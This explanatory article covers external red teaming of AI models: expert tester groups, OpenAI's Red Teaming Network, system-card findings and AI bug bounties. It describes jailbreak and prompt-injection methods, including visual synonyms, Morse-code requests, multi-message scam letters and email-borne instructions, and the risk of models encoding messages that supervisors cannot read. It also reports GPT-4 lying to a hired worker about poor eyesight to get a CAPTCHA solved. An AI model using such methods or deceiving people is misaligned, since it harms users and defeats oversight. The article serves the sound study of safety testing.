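# External red teaming of AI models: expert networks, bug bounties and government testers

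## What external testing of AI models involves

In external testing, people outside the company that built an AI model attack it or measure it, often before the public can use it. The testers may be individuals or organisations, and the developer may invite them, pay them, have a contract with them or not know of them at all. In 2022 they were mostly academics and other professionals approached by OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT. By 2026 they also included specialist evaluation groups, security researchers who look for flaws in return for rewards, and government institutes in the UK and the US. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) describes similar variety in testers' working arrangements: some are salaried and some volunteer, and only some can see the inner workings of the system they test.

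Developers invite outsiders to test their models for their expertise and to build trust. In its *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024), a submission to the US standards agency, OpenAI acknowledged that no single organisation can easily employ first-rate experts in every subject that bears on AI safety. In *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (2024), OpenAI's Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues argued that independent experts reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. They also recommended in-house testing where trade secrets or legal concerns make outside access impractical, which means the company decides what outsiders can see.

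### Red teaming, evaluation and audit

Red teaming an AI model means searching it for harmful behaviour, or for ways past its safeguards, by acting as an adversary would. The safeguards are the developer's measures to prevent harmful use, including training the model to refuse, filters, monitoring and account controls. Red teaming is like a shop paying a stranger to try to shoplift by any method he chooses. If he succeeds, the owner learns that a gap exists, but not how much real thieves steal.

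An evaluation is a repeatable test that measures what a model can do or how well its safeguards hold. Like a car crash test, it uses the same conditions each time so that results can be compared. For GPT-4, the language model it released in March 2023, OpenAI wrote prompts designed to draw out hate speech, self-harm advice and illicit advice, then used software and human reviewers to identify bad answers from successive versions. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, the document on risks and tests that accompanied the model, reported that GPT-4 was 82% less likely than its predecessor, GPT-3.5, to answer requests for forbidden content.

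Developers can turn red teamers' findings into evaluations. Ahmad and colleagues describe how testers of the image generator DALL-E 3 found ways to obtain sexual images, self-harm imagery and pictures suited to misinformation. OpenAI used GPT-4 to write many more prompts like the testers' own, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system either refused each one or rewrote it harmlessly before generating an image. Such evaluations matter because red teaming covers breadth at the expense of depth and, as OpenAI acknowledged to the standards agency, cannot by itself establish how likely or severe a harm is.

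An audit adds a standard and a verdict to testing. An accountant who audits a charity checks its books against rules the charity did not write, and can decline to sign. OpenAI has never presented its expert red teaming as an audit. In its call for the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of testers, OpenAI (2023) described the work as a complement to third-party audits. Ahmad and colleagues likewise wrote that red teaming needs thresholds from outside the company and some way to hold the company to account for the risks testers discover. Without a threshold, a tester can show that a model gives dangerous advice, but the company that wants to release the model still decides whether it is too dangerous to release.

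### The expert groups for DALL-E 2 and GPT-4

OpenAI says it began using outside experts in early 2022, to test DALL-E 2, a system that turned written descriptions into pictures. According to Vox's *A new AI draws delightful and not-so-delightful images* (2022), the company invited 23 external researchers that February to find as many flaws as they could. One of their main suggestions was to restrict the first release to trusted users. OpenAI agreed and at first gave access to only about 400 people, including its own staff and board members and academics and artists it had chosen. None of them could use the images commercially. The testers also got sexual content past the filters with "visual synonyms", words for innocent things that look like forbidden things, and OpenAI strengthened the filters before it deployed the system.

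The GPT-4 group was larger. OpenAI finished training the model in August 2022, began recruiting testers that month and eventually engaged more than 50 experts, 41 of whom it thanked by name in the system card. Their fields included chemistry, nuclear risk, cybersecurity, law, education and healthcare. *OpenAI's red team* (Murgia, 2023), a Financial Times article based on interviews with more than a dozen of the testers, reported that those interviewed each spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, most of them for about $100 an hour. If they were typical, 50 testers worked 500 to 2,000 hours in total for at most $200,000 in fees, a small sum for what was then the most thorough outside examination of a leading language model.

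Testers working on weapons put the same questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines, and found that the model sometimes cut several hours from the research without making it less accurate, but its longer answers were more likely to contain errors. Cybersecurity experts found that it could explain some vulnerabilities in short pieces of code but was poor at building working attacks on them. Roya Pakzad, who studies technology and human rights, tested it in English and Farsi and told Murgia that it invented more names, numbers and events in Farsi. Another tester gave GPT-4 a set of chemistry tools and got it to find a purchasable alternative to a leukaemia drug. The tester then tried to buy one of the proposed chemicals. The supplier insisted on a university or laboratory address, but the compound still arrived at the tester's home.

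OpenAI admitted that its testers' backgrounds shaped what they looked for. They tended to have advanced degrees or industry experience and ties to English-speaking Western countries, so the exercise probably favoured the risks that already worried academics and AI firms. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester.

Many of the participants Murgia interviewed called the exercise rigorous, and several of the security testers saw the model's answers become considerably safer over the months. But within weeks of the launch, Aviv Ovadya, a Harvard researcher in the group, argued in Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, "red team" member says* (2023) that such testing had to go further.

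OpenAI assembled each group for a single launch. In its 2023 call, the company contrasted the new network with these earlier "one-off engagements". By 2024 the number of testers had also grown. The *GPT-4o System Card* mentions more than 100 external red teamers.

### What each kind of access can reveal

Developers first train a model on a vast amount of text, then train it further to follow some instructions and refuse others, and finally add filters, monitoring and staff who can suspend accounts. Testers can test the model at any of these stages, and Ahmad and colleagues compare testing at four stages.

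| Version tested | What testers can learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Early version without safeguards | What the model can do when nothing holds it back; risks that nobody anticipated | Gaps in the planned safeguards; often the model's full ability, because raw versions are awkward to use |
| Version with partial safeguards | Whether the model's own refusals hold; abilities that later training has added | How safe the complete product will be |
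| Finished system before release | Whether some of the filters around the model hold as well | Whether the company detects and stops abusers, since that machinery may not yet be running |
| Released product | What a real user meets, enforcement included | Nothing about the product itself, but the findings come after users have had access |

Starting external tests early gives the developer months to respond, but a better model or a new filter may make the findings obsolete before launch. If testers start late, they examine something close to the real product, but the developer has almost no time to change it.

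With GPT-4, OpenAI found that its experts struggled to get anything useful out of the raw model, so it gave them a version trained to follow instructions and very little else. Nathan Labenz, co-founder of a video software company and a member of the group, found that this version would do its best with any request. When he played an anti-AI radical, it proposed assassinating leading figures in the field, by name and with reasons. Developers now call such a version a helpful-only model and use it to measure ability without interference from refusals. Late in the project, OpenAI supplied a second version that it expected to refuse unsafe requests, but Labenz found that it still answered a question about how to kill as many people as possible. He describes both findings in *Did I get Sam Altman fired from OpenAI?* (2023). The assassination plan showed what GPT-4 could do unrestrained, while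 the later failure exposed a flaw in a safeguard that did not exist in the earlier version and so could not have been tested there.

The Alignment Research Center (ARC)'s work on GPT-4 shows the limits of early access. OpenAI asked ARC, a research group, to test whether the model could survive and spread without human help. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and hand tasks to copies of itself, then tested whether it could use a cloud account and a little money to earn more and set up further copies. It could not, though in one task it persuaded a hired worker to solve a CAPTCHA by claiming to have poor eyesight. But ARC never had access to the final version, which could handle longer texts and solved problems better, and it could not fine-tune the model (train it further on the task). OpenAI wrote that a reliable judgement would require both.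 ARC therefore established only that some earlier versions of GPT-4 failed at the task without extra training.

Some flaws appear only after release, for example when a model is connected to another system. OpenAI connected GPT-4 to the image generator DALL-E 3 after GPT-4's launch, so the experts who tested GPT-4 in 2022 could not test the combination. Shane Jones, a software engineer, pointed out publicly that the two together would sometimes draw an image requested in Morse code that they refused to draw when asked in English.

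### From a flaw to a fix

A tester's access determines what they can find, but what happens to the findings depends on the terms of the arrangement. Four of those terms matter in every case.

Independence is the tester's freedom from the developer's influence, which depends on who selected them and what they stand to gain or lose besides pay. Compensation covers who pays, and for what. The two affect each other. Leonard Tang, chief executive of Haize Labs, a company that sells red teaming, told Sherwood News that a third-party tester should be free of any conflict of interest, and also that OpenAI had paid his firm for its work on GPT-4o. Payment does not prove bias, and refusing to pay would exclude anyone who cannot do forty hours of skilled work unpaid. Even unpaid testers gain something, because seeing a model early is an advantage in research or business. Ahmad and colleagues list this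 among the problems with external red teaming.

Confidentiality covers what the tester must keep secret, and for how long. Developers usually secure it with a non-disclosure agreement (NDA), a contract that forbids testers to reveal what they learn except as it allows. There is a good case for some secrecy, because publishing a working attack lets others use it. Disclosure concerns who decides what the public eventually reads. For GPT-4, OpenAI wrote the account, chose the examples and stated that taking part did not imply endorsement of its plans. OpenAI wrote in the system card that red teamers could not get the model to engineer new biochemical substances. Andrew White, a chemical engineer at the University of Rochester and one of the red teamers, told Murgia that he had used GPT-4 to suggest an entirely new nerve agent. Both statements can be true, since suggesting a compound is easier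 than engineering one, but they give readers rather different impressions.

A finding leads to change only if the tester can reach the flaw and has both a reason and permission to report it, and someone then acts on the report. This process can easily fail. Suppose a company is about to release a chatbot with a fraud filter that checks each message separately. A user asks for a friendly letter from a bank, then for a line inviting the reader to confirm their account details, then for a tone that would reassure a pensioner. The user ends up with a usable scam letter, even though no single message looks suspicious.

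A fraud investigator testing an early version of the chatbot will never find this flaw in the filter, because the filter has not been added yet and the model writes scam letters at the first request. A chemist testing the finished system might find it by chance, but the company is paying her to test chemistry, her hours have run out, and nobody will pay for the afternoon it takes to write the problem up. An ordinary user who notices it may keep quiet for fear of losing his account. If the chemist reports it anyway, her contract lets her tell only the company, so she cannot warn the banks or a rival developer whose filter works the same way. The company's staff then find that no policy covers requests spread over several messages, and because the launch is nine days away, they leave the report for the next version.

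DALL-E 2's testers recommended a restricted release, and OpenAI restricted it. By Labenz's own account, his experience with GPT-4 was different. He worked 80 hours a week for two months without pay. He told OpenAI that he supported the launch but that the company did not have the model under control, and asked whether it had set any conditions for release. The staff thanked him and said they could not discuss it. He then consulted friends in AI safety research and spoke to a member of OpenAI's board, who had seen a demonstration of GPT-4 but never used it. When the company learned that he was talking to outsiders, it removed him from the red team. One of his test prompts, which told the model to act as a con artist extracting information from a chosen target, worked on every version of GPT-4 until the November 2023 Turbo model refused it. Labenz wrote that a subtler wording still worked.

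## OpenAI's Red Teaming Network of 2023

In September 2023, OpenAI advertised for outside testers to join its Red Teaming Network, a standing pool meant to replace the groups it had assembled for each launch.

### The terms of the call

OpenAI described the network as a "bench of subject matter experts" that it could call on at several stages of a model's life, including after release. Staff would choose members to suit each project and look for new perspectives in later ones, so members would not test every model. A member might work as little as 5 to 10 hours a year, whereas the GPT-4 testers who spoke to the Financial Times had each spent 10 to 40 hours on that model alone.

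The call named 26 fields. Some, such as chemistry, biology and cybersecurity, were relevant to concerns about weapons and hacking. Others, including anthropology, finance, child safety and linguistics, had more to do with everyday uses of chatbots. OpenAI asked for demonstrated expertise in a relevant field, a passion for improving AI safety and no conflicts of interest. It also looked for people from under-represented groups, people from many countries and people fluent in more than one language. Technical skill and experience with AI were optional. The emphasis on geography and languages addressed the Western slant of the GPT-4 red-teaming group, which OpenAI had acknowledged in the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

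OpenAI did not define a conflict of interest. An employee of a rival developer would presumably have one, but it is less clear whether the company would say the same of an academic whose next paper depends on early access, or a consultant who hopes to sell it more work. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledged a year later that red teamers often have such interests. A strict definition would exclude many of the people best able to do the work, so OpenAI presumably applies a looser one.

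OpenAI pays members for the time they spend on projects, but the call did not state a rate. The work requires people to think like attackers and look at harmful material, which can damage their mental health. Ahmad and colleagues therefore see fair pay as partly a form of protection, and they also recommend informed consent and psychological support.

Members work under an NDA, and OpenAI warned applicants that their involvement might remain confidential "for an indefinite period". They can still publish their own research, take other jobs and discuss general methods with one another between projects. A member could write a paper on how to test chatbots for medical errors, but could not reveal that an unreleased OpenAI model had made such an error, except as the agreement allowed. OpenAI told applicants that it had historically published many of its red teaming findings in system cards and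 blog posts, but did not say it had published all of them.

OpenAI was fairly modest about what the network would prove. It called the network a complement to third-party audits and explained in a footnote that people used "red teaming" for everything from open-ended exploration to feedback on how serious a flaw was. It was working towards clearer terms, partly to avoid "false assurances", but kept "red teaming" for simplicity.

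### How OpenAI runs a campaign

OpenAI calls each project a campaign, meaning a defined effort to test one model, one product or one kind of problem. Ahmad and colleagues describe how the company designs campaigns for all its external red teaming, not just the network's. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) condenses their account into four steps.

OpenAI's staff first work out who might do harm with the model, to whom and how, drawing on early test results, past problems with content rules and the uses they expect. They then write questions for each area of risk. In cybersecurity, for instance, they might ask whether the model makes it faster or cheaper to find bugs or write convincing phishing emails. Staff go first because they have seen the early results and know how they built the model. This is sensible, since outsiders would otherwise spend many paid hours learning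 what the staff could quickly tell them. But it means that the company makes the first list of risks, and only the outside experts it invites can add to that list later.

The priorities then determine who takes part. For GPT-4, OpenAI wanted people who knew natural science and cybersecurity, and others who could test whether the model would act on its own or seek power. For DALL-E 3, experience with misleading or biased images mattered more. Staff also consider testers' education, gender, age, location and languages. A standing pool should make selection quicker, because staff can search a list of people they have already vetted. The choice of testers also limits what a campaign can find. For example, a group with no one who speaks Swahili or understands pensions will miss harmful pension advice in Swahili.

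OpenAI also chooses which version of the model testers see, which determines whether they can look for hidden abilities or for holes in the filters. It may give them access through a programming interface (API), which lets them send hundreds of prompts automatically, or through the consumer app, which shows them what a customer would see. It can also use a special platform that displays several answers side by side and asks set questions about them. The instructions may leave testers free to explore or give them particular threats to test. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a chat window encourages exploration, while a screen built for labelling data directs people to specific tasks. The more directed approach gives OpenAI comparable results but fewer unexpected findings.

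Testers usually report their findings in a set format, recording the prompt and the answer, naming the type of problem, grading the risk on a scale and explaining the grade. This format works well for a single dangerous answer but poorly for a conversation that goes wrong gradually over forty messages, or for harm that arises only when the model operates another program. Ahmad and colleagues accept that the format will have to change as systems become more complicated.

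After testers submit their reports, staff decide whether each example falls under an existing policy and, if so, whether it breaks that policy. If no policy applies, they decide whether to write one or to change how they want the model to behave. The paper says that testers and the company may disagree about what is acceptable, but it describes no way for a tester to contest the company's view. This review probably affects what happens to a finding more than any other step, because staff have no reason to fix an answer they consider acceptable, even if the tester is certain it is harmful.

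Finally, OpenAI turns some of the findings into automated tests. GPT-4's red teamers discovered that the model could encode and decode text in formats such as Base64, which turns data into unreadable strings of letters and digits. Staff then tested whether the model could encode or compress a message so that another model could recover it. Two models with that ability might exchange messages that a human supervisor could not easily read. Expert campaigns are slow and expensive, and Ahmad and colleagues argue that companies get the most from them by reusing the findings in this way. Automated tests can check every later model at little cost, but they cover only the kinds of problem that somebody has already found.

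### What the testers found

OpenAI has given a particularly detailed account of the campaign for GPT-4o, a model that can hold a spoken conversation. Between early March and late June 2024, it gave access to more than 100 outsiders, who together spoke 45 languages and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Ten began by testing early versions that were limited to one question and one answer at a time. Thirty tested a version with the first safeguards. Two further rounds had 65 testers each, and those in the last round used the voice feature in the iPhone app. The rounds add up to 170 places, so many people probably took part in more than one.

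The fields of expertise these testers reported are the same 26, in the same order, as those in the 2023 call. OpenAI's *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), which answers a questionnaire for the G7 countries, describes the network and immediately afterwards gives the GPT-4o campaign as an example of OpenAI's red teaming. Many of the testers were probably network members, though OpenAI has not given a figure.

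The red teamers' strangest discovery was that GPT-4o sometimes imitated the person talking to it. In a recording that OpenAI published, the model exclaims "No!" and then, without being asked, continues in a voice much like the red teamer's. Someone who could trigger this deliberately might use it for fraud or impersonation, and ordinary users would find it alarming. OpenAI trained the model to use only a few preset voices and added a detector that stops it mid-speech if the voice changes. In OpenAI's own tests, the detector caught every meaningful deviation. The underlying weakness remained, however, and OpenAI warned that the system might refuse too often in conversations that were not in English. The red teamers spoke 45 languages between them, and their recordings helped to show that the detector performed unevenly across languages.

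When OpenAI published GPT-4o's system card in August 2024, it listed several of the testers' other findings as problems for which its remedies were still at an early stage or in development. Testers got the model to repeat falsehoods and invent conspiracy theories aloud, and worried that an emotional voice would make such claims more persuasive. OpenAI measured the persuasiveness of the voice feature and rated the risk low. Testers also heard the model speak foreign languages in a non-native accent. Background noise, echoes and interruptions seemed to weaken its safeguards, although the evidence was anecdotal.

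The "visual synonyms" that got past DALL-E 2's filters in 2022 showed that a filter looking for forbidden words can let through requests for forbidden images. Testers found similar gaps in Sora, which generates short videos. According to OpenAI's *Sora System Card* (2024), red teamers in nine countries tested more than 15,000 generated videos and images between September and December 2024. They found that certain scene settings weakened the safeguards against sexual content. They also used the most worrying result so far as the starting material for the next request, until they had something that no single prompt would have produced. In response, OpenAI tightened its filters on prompts, uploads and finished videos.

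OpenAI has published less about what outsiders found when testing o1, a family of models that reason at length before answering. It described the topics they tested but did not report the results or the number of testers. The testers tried jailbreaks (methods of getting a model to ignore its safeguards), asked for help with planning attacks and examined the models' abilities in science and AI research. Scientists judged how well the models could write protocols for biological experiments and how they handled laboratory safety.

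The largest campaigns with published numbers are those for GPT-5. OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports more than 5,000 hours of work by over 400 external testers and experts, or roughly 12 hours each. One group of 25 people from defence, intelligence, law enforcement and security tried to plan violent attacks using two models at once, GPT-5's reasoning version and the older o3, without knowing which was which. They judged GPT-5 safer in 65% of comparisons. OpenAI attributed this to the amount of detail in the answers and to a new form of training that teaches the model to give a safe partial answer where older models either complied or refused. The blind design is better than asking experts for their impressions, but it only compares a model with its predecessor, and the safer model may still give an attacker useful help.

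OpenAI credited the network by name in its *Sora 2 System Card* (2025). Members tested the new video system's safeguards against sexual content, extremism, self-harm and political persuasion, as well as its rules on young users and the use of real people's likenesses. They tried forbidden uploads and jailbreaks, and suggested improvements. OpenAI used the findings to adjust its filters, its blocked-word lists and the thresholds at which its classifiers intervene.

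The card also includes results from an automated evaluation built from thousands of hostile prompts that OpenAI had gathered through red teaming, though it does not specify how many came from the network. The safeguards blocked between 95.1% and 99.7% of unsafe videos, depending on the category. The rate was lowest for violence and gore, where about one unsafe video in twenty got through. These results measure how well the whole system performed, but the card does not link any particular fix to a network member's report.

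### How independent the members are

Ahmad and colleagues list independent assessment as one of the four purposes of external red teaming. Network members have careers outside OpenAI and bring knowledge that its staff lack, but the company selects them, pays them, sets the questions and decides what to publish. They earn money from the network only when OpenAI invites them to another project, which gives them a reason to stay on good terms with the company. There is no public evidence that OpenAI has stopped inviting a member because of unwelcome findings, though the NDA might make it difficult for such a member to describe the findings.

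In August 2025, a critic in Tech Policy Press asked OpenAI to show how it mediates and acts on red teamers' findings, and suggested a fuller transparency report to build on the existing model card. The article was about a separate public red-teaming challenge that OpenAI had launched, but the request applies more strongly to the network, because participants in a public challenge at least know the rules and can see the model for themselves.

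OpenAI has three good reasons for its approach. First, as models improve, testers need more expertise to recognise a dangerous answer. Somebody with no training in virology cannot tell a workable protocol from a plausible-looking mistake, and few virologists have time to spare. Second, a company preparing a launch cannot spend months finding such people and checking their backgrounds. Third, the findings themselves can be dangerous, so Ahmad and colleagues recommend strict control over access and information.

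These reasons justify choosing testers carefully and keeping working attacks secret, but not withholding how many problems the testers reported or how many the company fixed. OpenAI has shown that it can publish such totals safely. For GPT-5, two outside groups spent two weeks testing prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in a web page or email in the hope that the model will obey them. OpenAI reported that the groups submitted 47 findings, of which it identified 10 as notable, and that it changed some safeguards before release and planned further work on the rest. Readers can learn something about the state of the product from those two numbers, which are of almost no use to an attacker. The Sora 2 card contains no equivalent count for the network.

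Indefinite confidentiality is also hard to justify by the danger of disclosure alone. Describing a flaw is much less risky once the company has fixed it, although an attack on one developer's model sometimes works on another's. A fixed delay, which could be extended for particular findings, would deal with most of the risk. Under the current terms, members are more like expert consultants than independent auditors. They can tell OpenAI that it is wrong, but the public hears about it only if OpenAI allows it. OpenAI never promised an audit, so the fault lies mainly with anyone who treats a system card's mention of external red teaming as one.

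### The network in 2025 and 2026

OpenAI kept mentioning the network after 2024 but gave few details. In *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks*, released in February 2025 before an international AI summit in Paris, it called the network "extensive" and described the members as individual experts, research institutions and civil society organisations. Two months later OpenAI reported to the G7 scheme that its red teaming drew on the network. The Sora 2 credit followed in September. None of these documents gives the number of members.

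OpenAI has not published a membership list, a standard rate of pay or the number of members who have worked on a project. It has also not said how many of GPT-5's 400 testers belonged to the network. The published record is consistent with a network of fifty busy people or a thousand who rarely hear from the company.

The network's role in testing OpenAI's 2026 models is also unclear. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), published in April, reports targeted red teaming for advanced cybersecurity and biology, and feedback from nearly 200 early-access partners. It lists external red-teaming campaigns on OpenAI's cyber safeguards separately from the UK institute's tests. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI credited "expert humans and external testers", which could mean network members, contractors or both. ITPro has also reported that OpenAI planned to hire specialist red-teaming organisations to test for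 cyber risks, work that might once have gone to individual experts.

Automated systems now do much more of the searching. In November 2024 OpenAI described a method in which one model generates goals for an attacker and another is trained to achieve them. The second model receives a reward for each successful attack and an extra one if the attack differs from its earlier ones. The extra reward matters because automated systems had tended to repeat known attacks or produce new ones that failed. By the time of GPT-5.6, OpenAI had used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours (about 80 years) on one Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work across many harmful requests.

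Human testers are still useful. OpenAI compared the safety of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-5.6 using difficult requests, some from human red teaming and some from real use. It also retested Astra against jailbreaks from earlier testing. A network member who spent five hours on a model in 2024 may therefore have contributed a prompt that OpenAI still uses, though neither she nor the public would necessarily know.

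OpenAI has not publicly reopened recruitment to the network. In an early notice on the call's web page, it told applicants that the call might reopen "in the near future", but in November 2026 the page still listed the closing date as 1 December 2023 and announced no new round. OpenAI may have added members privately, but its later open invitations to outside researchers were for other schemes. In December 2024 it invited safety researchers to apply for early access to its next models. In April 2026 OpenAI (2026) opened applications for a Safety Fellowship, which supports independent safety and alignment research from September 2026 to February 2027.

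## Bug bounties and legal protection for uninvited researchers

Members of OpenAI's Red Teaming Network can test a model only when the company picks them for a project. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay for reports of specified kinds of flaw. Researchers choose when to start and how to attack, and the company pays only those who find something. Other people test models without joining any scheme. They can publish what they like, but they may lose their accounts, and a hostile company could sue them.

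### How a bounty works

OpenAI launched its first bounty in April 2023 through Bugcrowd, a firm that collects and sorts reports for its clients (OpenAI, 2023). OpenAI's July 2024 rules followed the usual pattern in software security. The company listed the systems in scope, meaning those that researchers were allowed to attack. It told researchers to use only their own accounts and to stop if they came across anyone else's data. Researchers had to prove the flaw, normally by writing down steps that the company's engineers could repeat. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, also requires proof in its security bounty and pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem.

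OpenAI's staff rate the severity of each flaw, which largely determines the payment. They start from Bugcrowd's standard scale but can change the rating at their discretion, and they promise a detailed explanation if they lower it. Researchers must keep the details confidential until OpenAI's security team authorises their release, which it aims to do within 90 days of receiving the report. The delay gives engineers time to fix the flaw before attackers learn of it. OpenAI also assigns numbers in the CVE list, a permanent public catalogue of security flaws, to problems that outsiders report (OpenAI, 2025).

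Rewards were modest for a long time. In 2023, OpenAI offered $200 to $20,000. According to the technology news site DIGIT, it had rewarded 417 security flaws by spring 2026, and the average reward over the previous three months was about $591. In September 2026, *Indian Hackers Used Anthropic's Claude To Breach OpenAI Systems* (Kanchwala, 2026) described three researchers who received $6,500 for their report after spending just under $3,000 on AI usage, which left them a little over $3,500 to share for their labour.

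OpenAI raised its rewards that November. The midpoints of the reward ranges for medium, high and critical flaws more than quadrupled on average (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). A critical flaw in a main product such as ChatGPT can now earn up to $30,000. An exceptional one can earn $100,000, or $172,000 with bonuses for a good report and for loyalty to the programme.

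### Paying for jailbreaks

OpenAI designed its 2023 bounty for ordinary software flaws, such as a bug that exposes another customer's data. It did not pay for getting a model to give criminal advice or write malicious code, and researchers had to report such problems through a separate feedback form instead of Bugcrowd. OpenAI said that safety problems in models are "not individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed". This is largely true. An engineer can often repair a faulty login page in an afternoon, whereas a company that blocks one jailbreak may find that a slightly different wording still works. But the exclusion meant that people good at finding jailbreaks had no financial reason to tell OpenAI about them.

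By August 2024, Anthropic was already running a small, invitation-only scheme that paid researchers who found safety flaws in its released models. Axios' *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws* slightly overstated the gap that month by reporting that no technology company had a formal process for paying independent researchers who found safety flaws in chatbots' answers. Anthropic's *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program* announced an additional bounty for safeguards that the company had not yet released. It offered up to $15,000 for a new universal jailbreak and accepted applications from people with experience of breaking language models.

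Anthropic avoided the fixability problem by setting a test with a clear pass mark. It gave participants ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harms and asked for a universal jailbreak, meaning one method that would get detailed answers to all ten. The target was a version of Claude protected by classifiers, separate filters that check both the user's request and the model's reply. According to Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), 183 people spent more than 3,000 hours trying over two months, and none of them succeeded. However, this prototype refused too many harmless requests and was expensive to run. A filter can stop more attacks by blocking more of everything, so the result did not show that Anthropic could protect a product people would want to use.

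In February 2025 Anthropic put an improved version online for a week and invited anyone to attack it, this time with eight questions about chemical weapons. It added prizes two days after the start. The 339 participants spent roughly 3,700 hours in total, and nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. Four entries then passed them all, one using what Anthropic judged to be a truly universal jailbreak. Anthropic paid $55,000 in prizes and published the winners' names and a general account of the successful methods.

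It is hard to say how much weaker the second system was than the first, because the public demonstration had fewer questions and more participants. An automated grader also told participants at once whether an answer was detailed enough, which a real attacker would have to find out in a laboratory. Anthropic left the filters unchanged all week, although in normal operation it could have investigated accounts that kept setting them off. Still, the demonstration revealed a flaw that the private bounty had not, and Anthropic described the outcome in enough detail for outsiders to debate it.

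Anthropic has since raised the reward and published less. Its *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) announced a short, invitation-only bounty that offered $25,000 and ended on 18 May 2025. Four days later, the company moved the participants to a new programme covering its Claude Opus 4 model, and its update that day did not report what they had found. The ongoing scheme, described in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, pays up to $35,000. The scope has also narrowed. The 2024 announcement mentioned cybersecurity as well as the four kinds of weapon, while the current programme mainly seeks jailbreaks that reveal detailed information about biological threats.

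### OpenAI's biology and safety bounties

OpenAI began paying for jailbreaks in July 2025, but only in private programs on biology and chemistry. OpenAI's *Agent bio bug bounty* (2025) offered $25,000 for a single prompt that would make ChatGPT agent, a product that can carry out tasks on the web, answer ten dangerous questions from a fresh conversation. It offered $10,000 to the first team that managed this with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) offered the same prizes and also required that the prompt not set off the moderation system. Both models were already in public use when testing began, so attackers could search for the same flaws at the same time. Anthropic's bounties of August 2024 and May 2025 instead covered filters that it had not yet deployed.

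For GPT-5.5, OpenAI reduced the number of questions to five and limited the test to one desktop coding application (OpenAI, *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program*, 2026). In July 2026, it made the biology bounty a permanent private programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). It did not say whether anyone had won the earlier prizes.

In March 2026, OpenAI launched a public Safety Bug Bounty (OpenAI, 2026). It covers harms that do not count as conventional security flaws, especially those involving agents, which are AI systems that take actions for a user. A typical case is a prompt injection that makes someone's agent send out private information. Researchers must show that such an attack works at least 50% of the time. They can also report ways to evade account bans and cases where a model reveals OpenAI's proprietary information about its reasoning.

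The public programme still excludes jailbreaks. OpenAI may make an exception for a flaw that leads directly to user harm and has a specific fix, but it will not pay for rude language or information that is easy to find with a search engine. SecurityWeek's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks* reports a top payment of $7,500, which requires a severe, consistently reproducible problem and clear steps for fixing it. In the first few days OpenAI rewarded two reports, paying an average of $500.

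| Programme | Who may enter | Top reward | What participants may disclose | Outcome published by the developer or bounty platform |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI security bounty, from April 2023 | Anyone | $20,000 at first; $172,000 with bonuses since November 2026 | Details, once OpenAI authorises it | 417 rewarded flaws by spring 2026 |
| Anthropic safeguard bounty, August 2024 | Invited applicants | $15,000 | Not specified in the announcement | No universal jailbreak among 183 participants |
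| Anthropic public demonstration, February 2025 | Anyone | $20,000 | Findings, under Anthropic's disclosure policy | One universal jailbreak; $55,000 paid |
| Anthropic safeguard bounty, May 2025 | Invited applicants | $25,000 | Not specified in the announcement | None in the announcement or its update |
| Anthropic ongoing safeguard bounty | Accepted applicants | $35,000 | The programme's existence and their own part in it | None on the programme page |
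| OpenAI biology bounties, July 2025 to April 2026 | Vetted applicants | $25,000 | No prompts, answers or findings, under an NDA | None in the announcements |
| OpenAI ongoing biology bounty, from July 2026 | Accepted applicants | $50,000 | Participants sign an NDA | None in the announcement |
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty, from March 2026 | Anyone | $7,500 | Same rules as the security bounty, with additions | Two rewards in the first days |

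### How scope and secrecy direct the search

Suppose a freelance researcher has found two flaws in a company's products. The first is that instructions hidden in an email can make the company's AI assistant forward the user's contacts to a stranger. The attack works in seven attempts out of ten, and the company's bounty covers it. She thinks there is a 40% chance that the company will accept the flaw as new and serious and pay her $5,000, so her expected payment is $2,000. The second is a jailbreak that makes the chatbot give detailed advice on stalking. It works every time, but the bounty excludes jailbreaks, so her expected payment for reporting it is zero.

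She could publish the jailbreak instead. She estimates a 10% chance that an article about it will bring her $8,000 of consulting work, which is worth $800 on average. There is also a 5% chance that the company will close the account she needs for a $4,000 job, an expected loss of $200, so publishing is worth $600 to her. If she cares only about money, she will report the email attack privately and publish the jailbreak, even though a stalker could use it that evening.

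Small changes in the rules would alter her choices. If the email attack worked only 40% of the time, it would fail a 50% reproducibility test and earn nothing, even though a criminal who sent it to 1,000 users would still steal the contacts of about 400. The threshold makes sense for the staff who check reports, because a flaw that appears once in a hundred attempts can take days to confirm. But how easy a flaw is to verify is only loosely related to how much harm it could do.

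A developer that requires secrecy may have to offer a larger bounty. Suppose the company also runs a private bounty with a $25,000 prize, and the researcher sees a 2% chance of winning it if she develops her jailbreak further. Her expected prize is $500, but she would have to sign an NDA and give up the $600 she expects from publishing, so she doesn't apply. If the company doubles the prize to $50,000, her expected prize rises to $1,000 and she applies. A developer can therefore buy silence by paying more, and the public will then learn less about the flaws that skilled researchers find.

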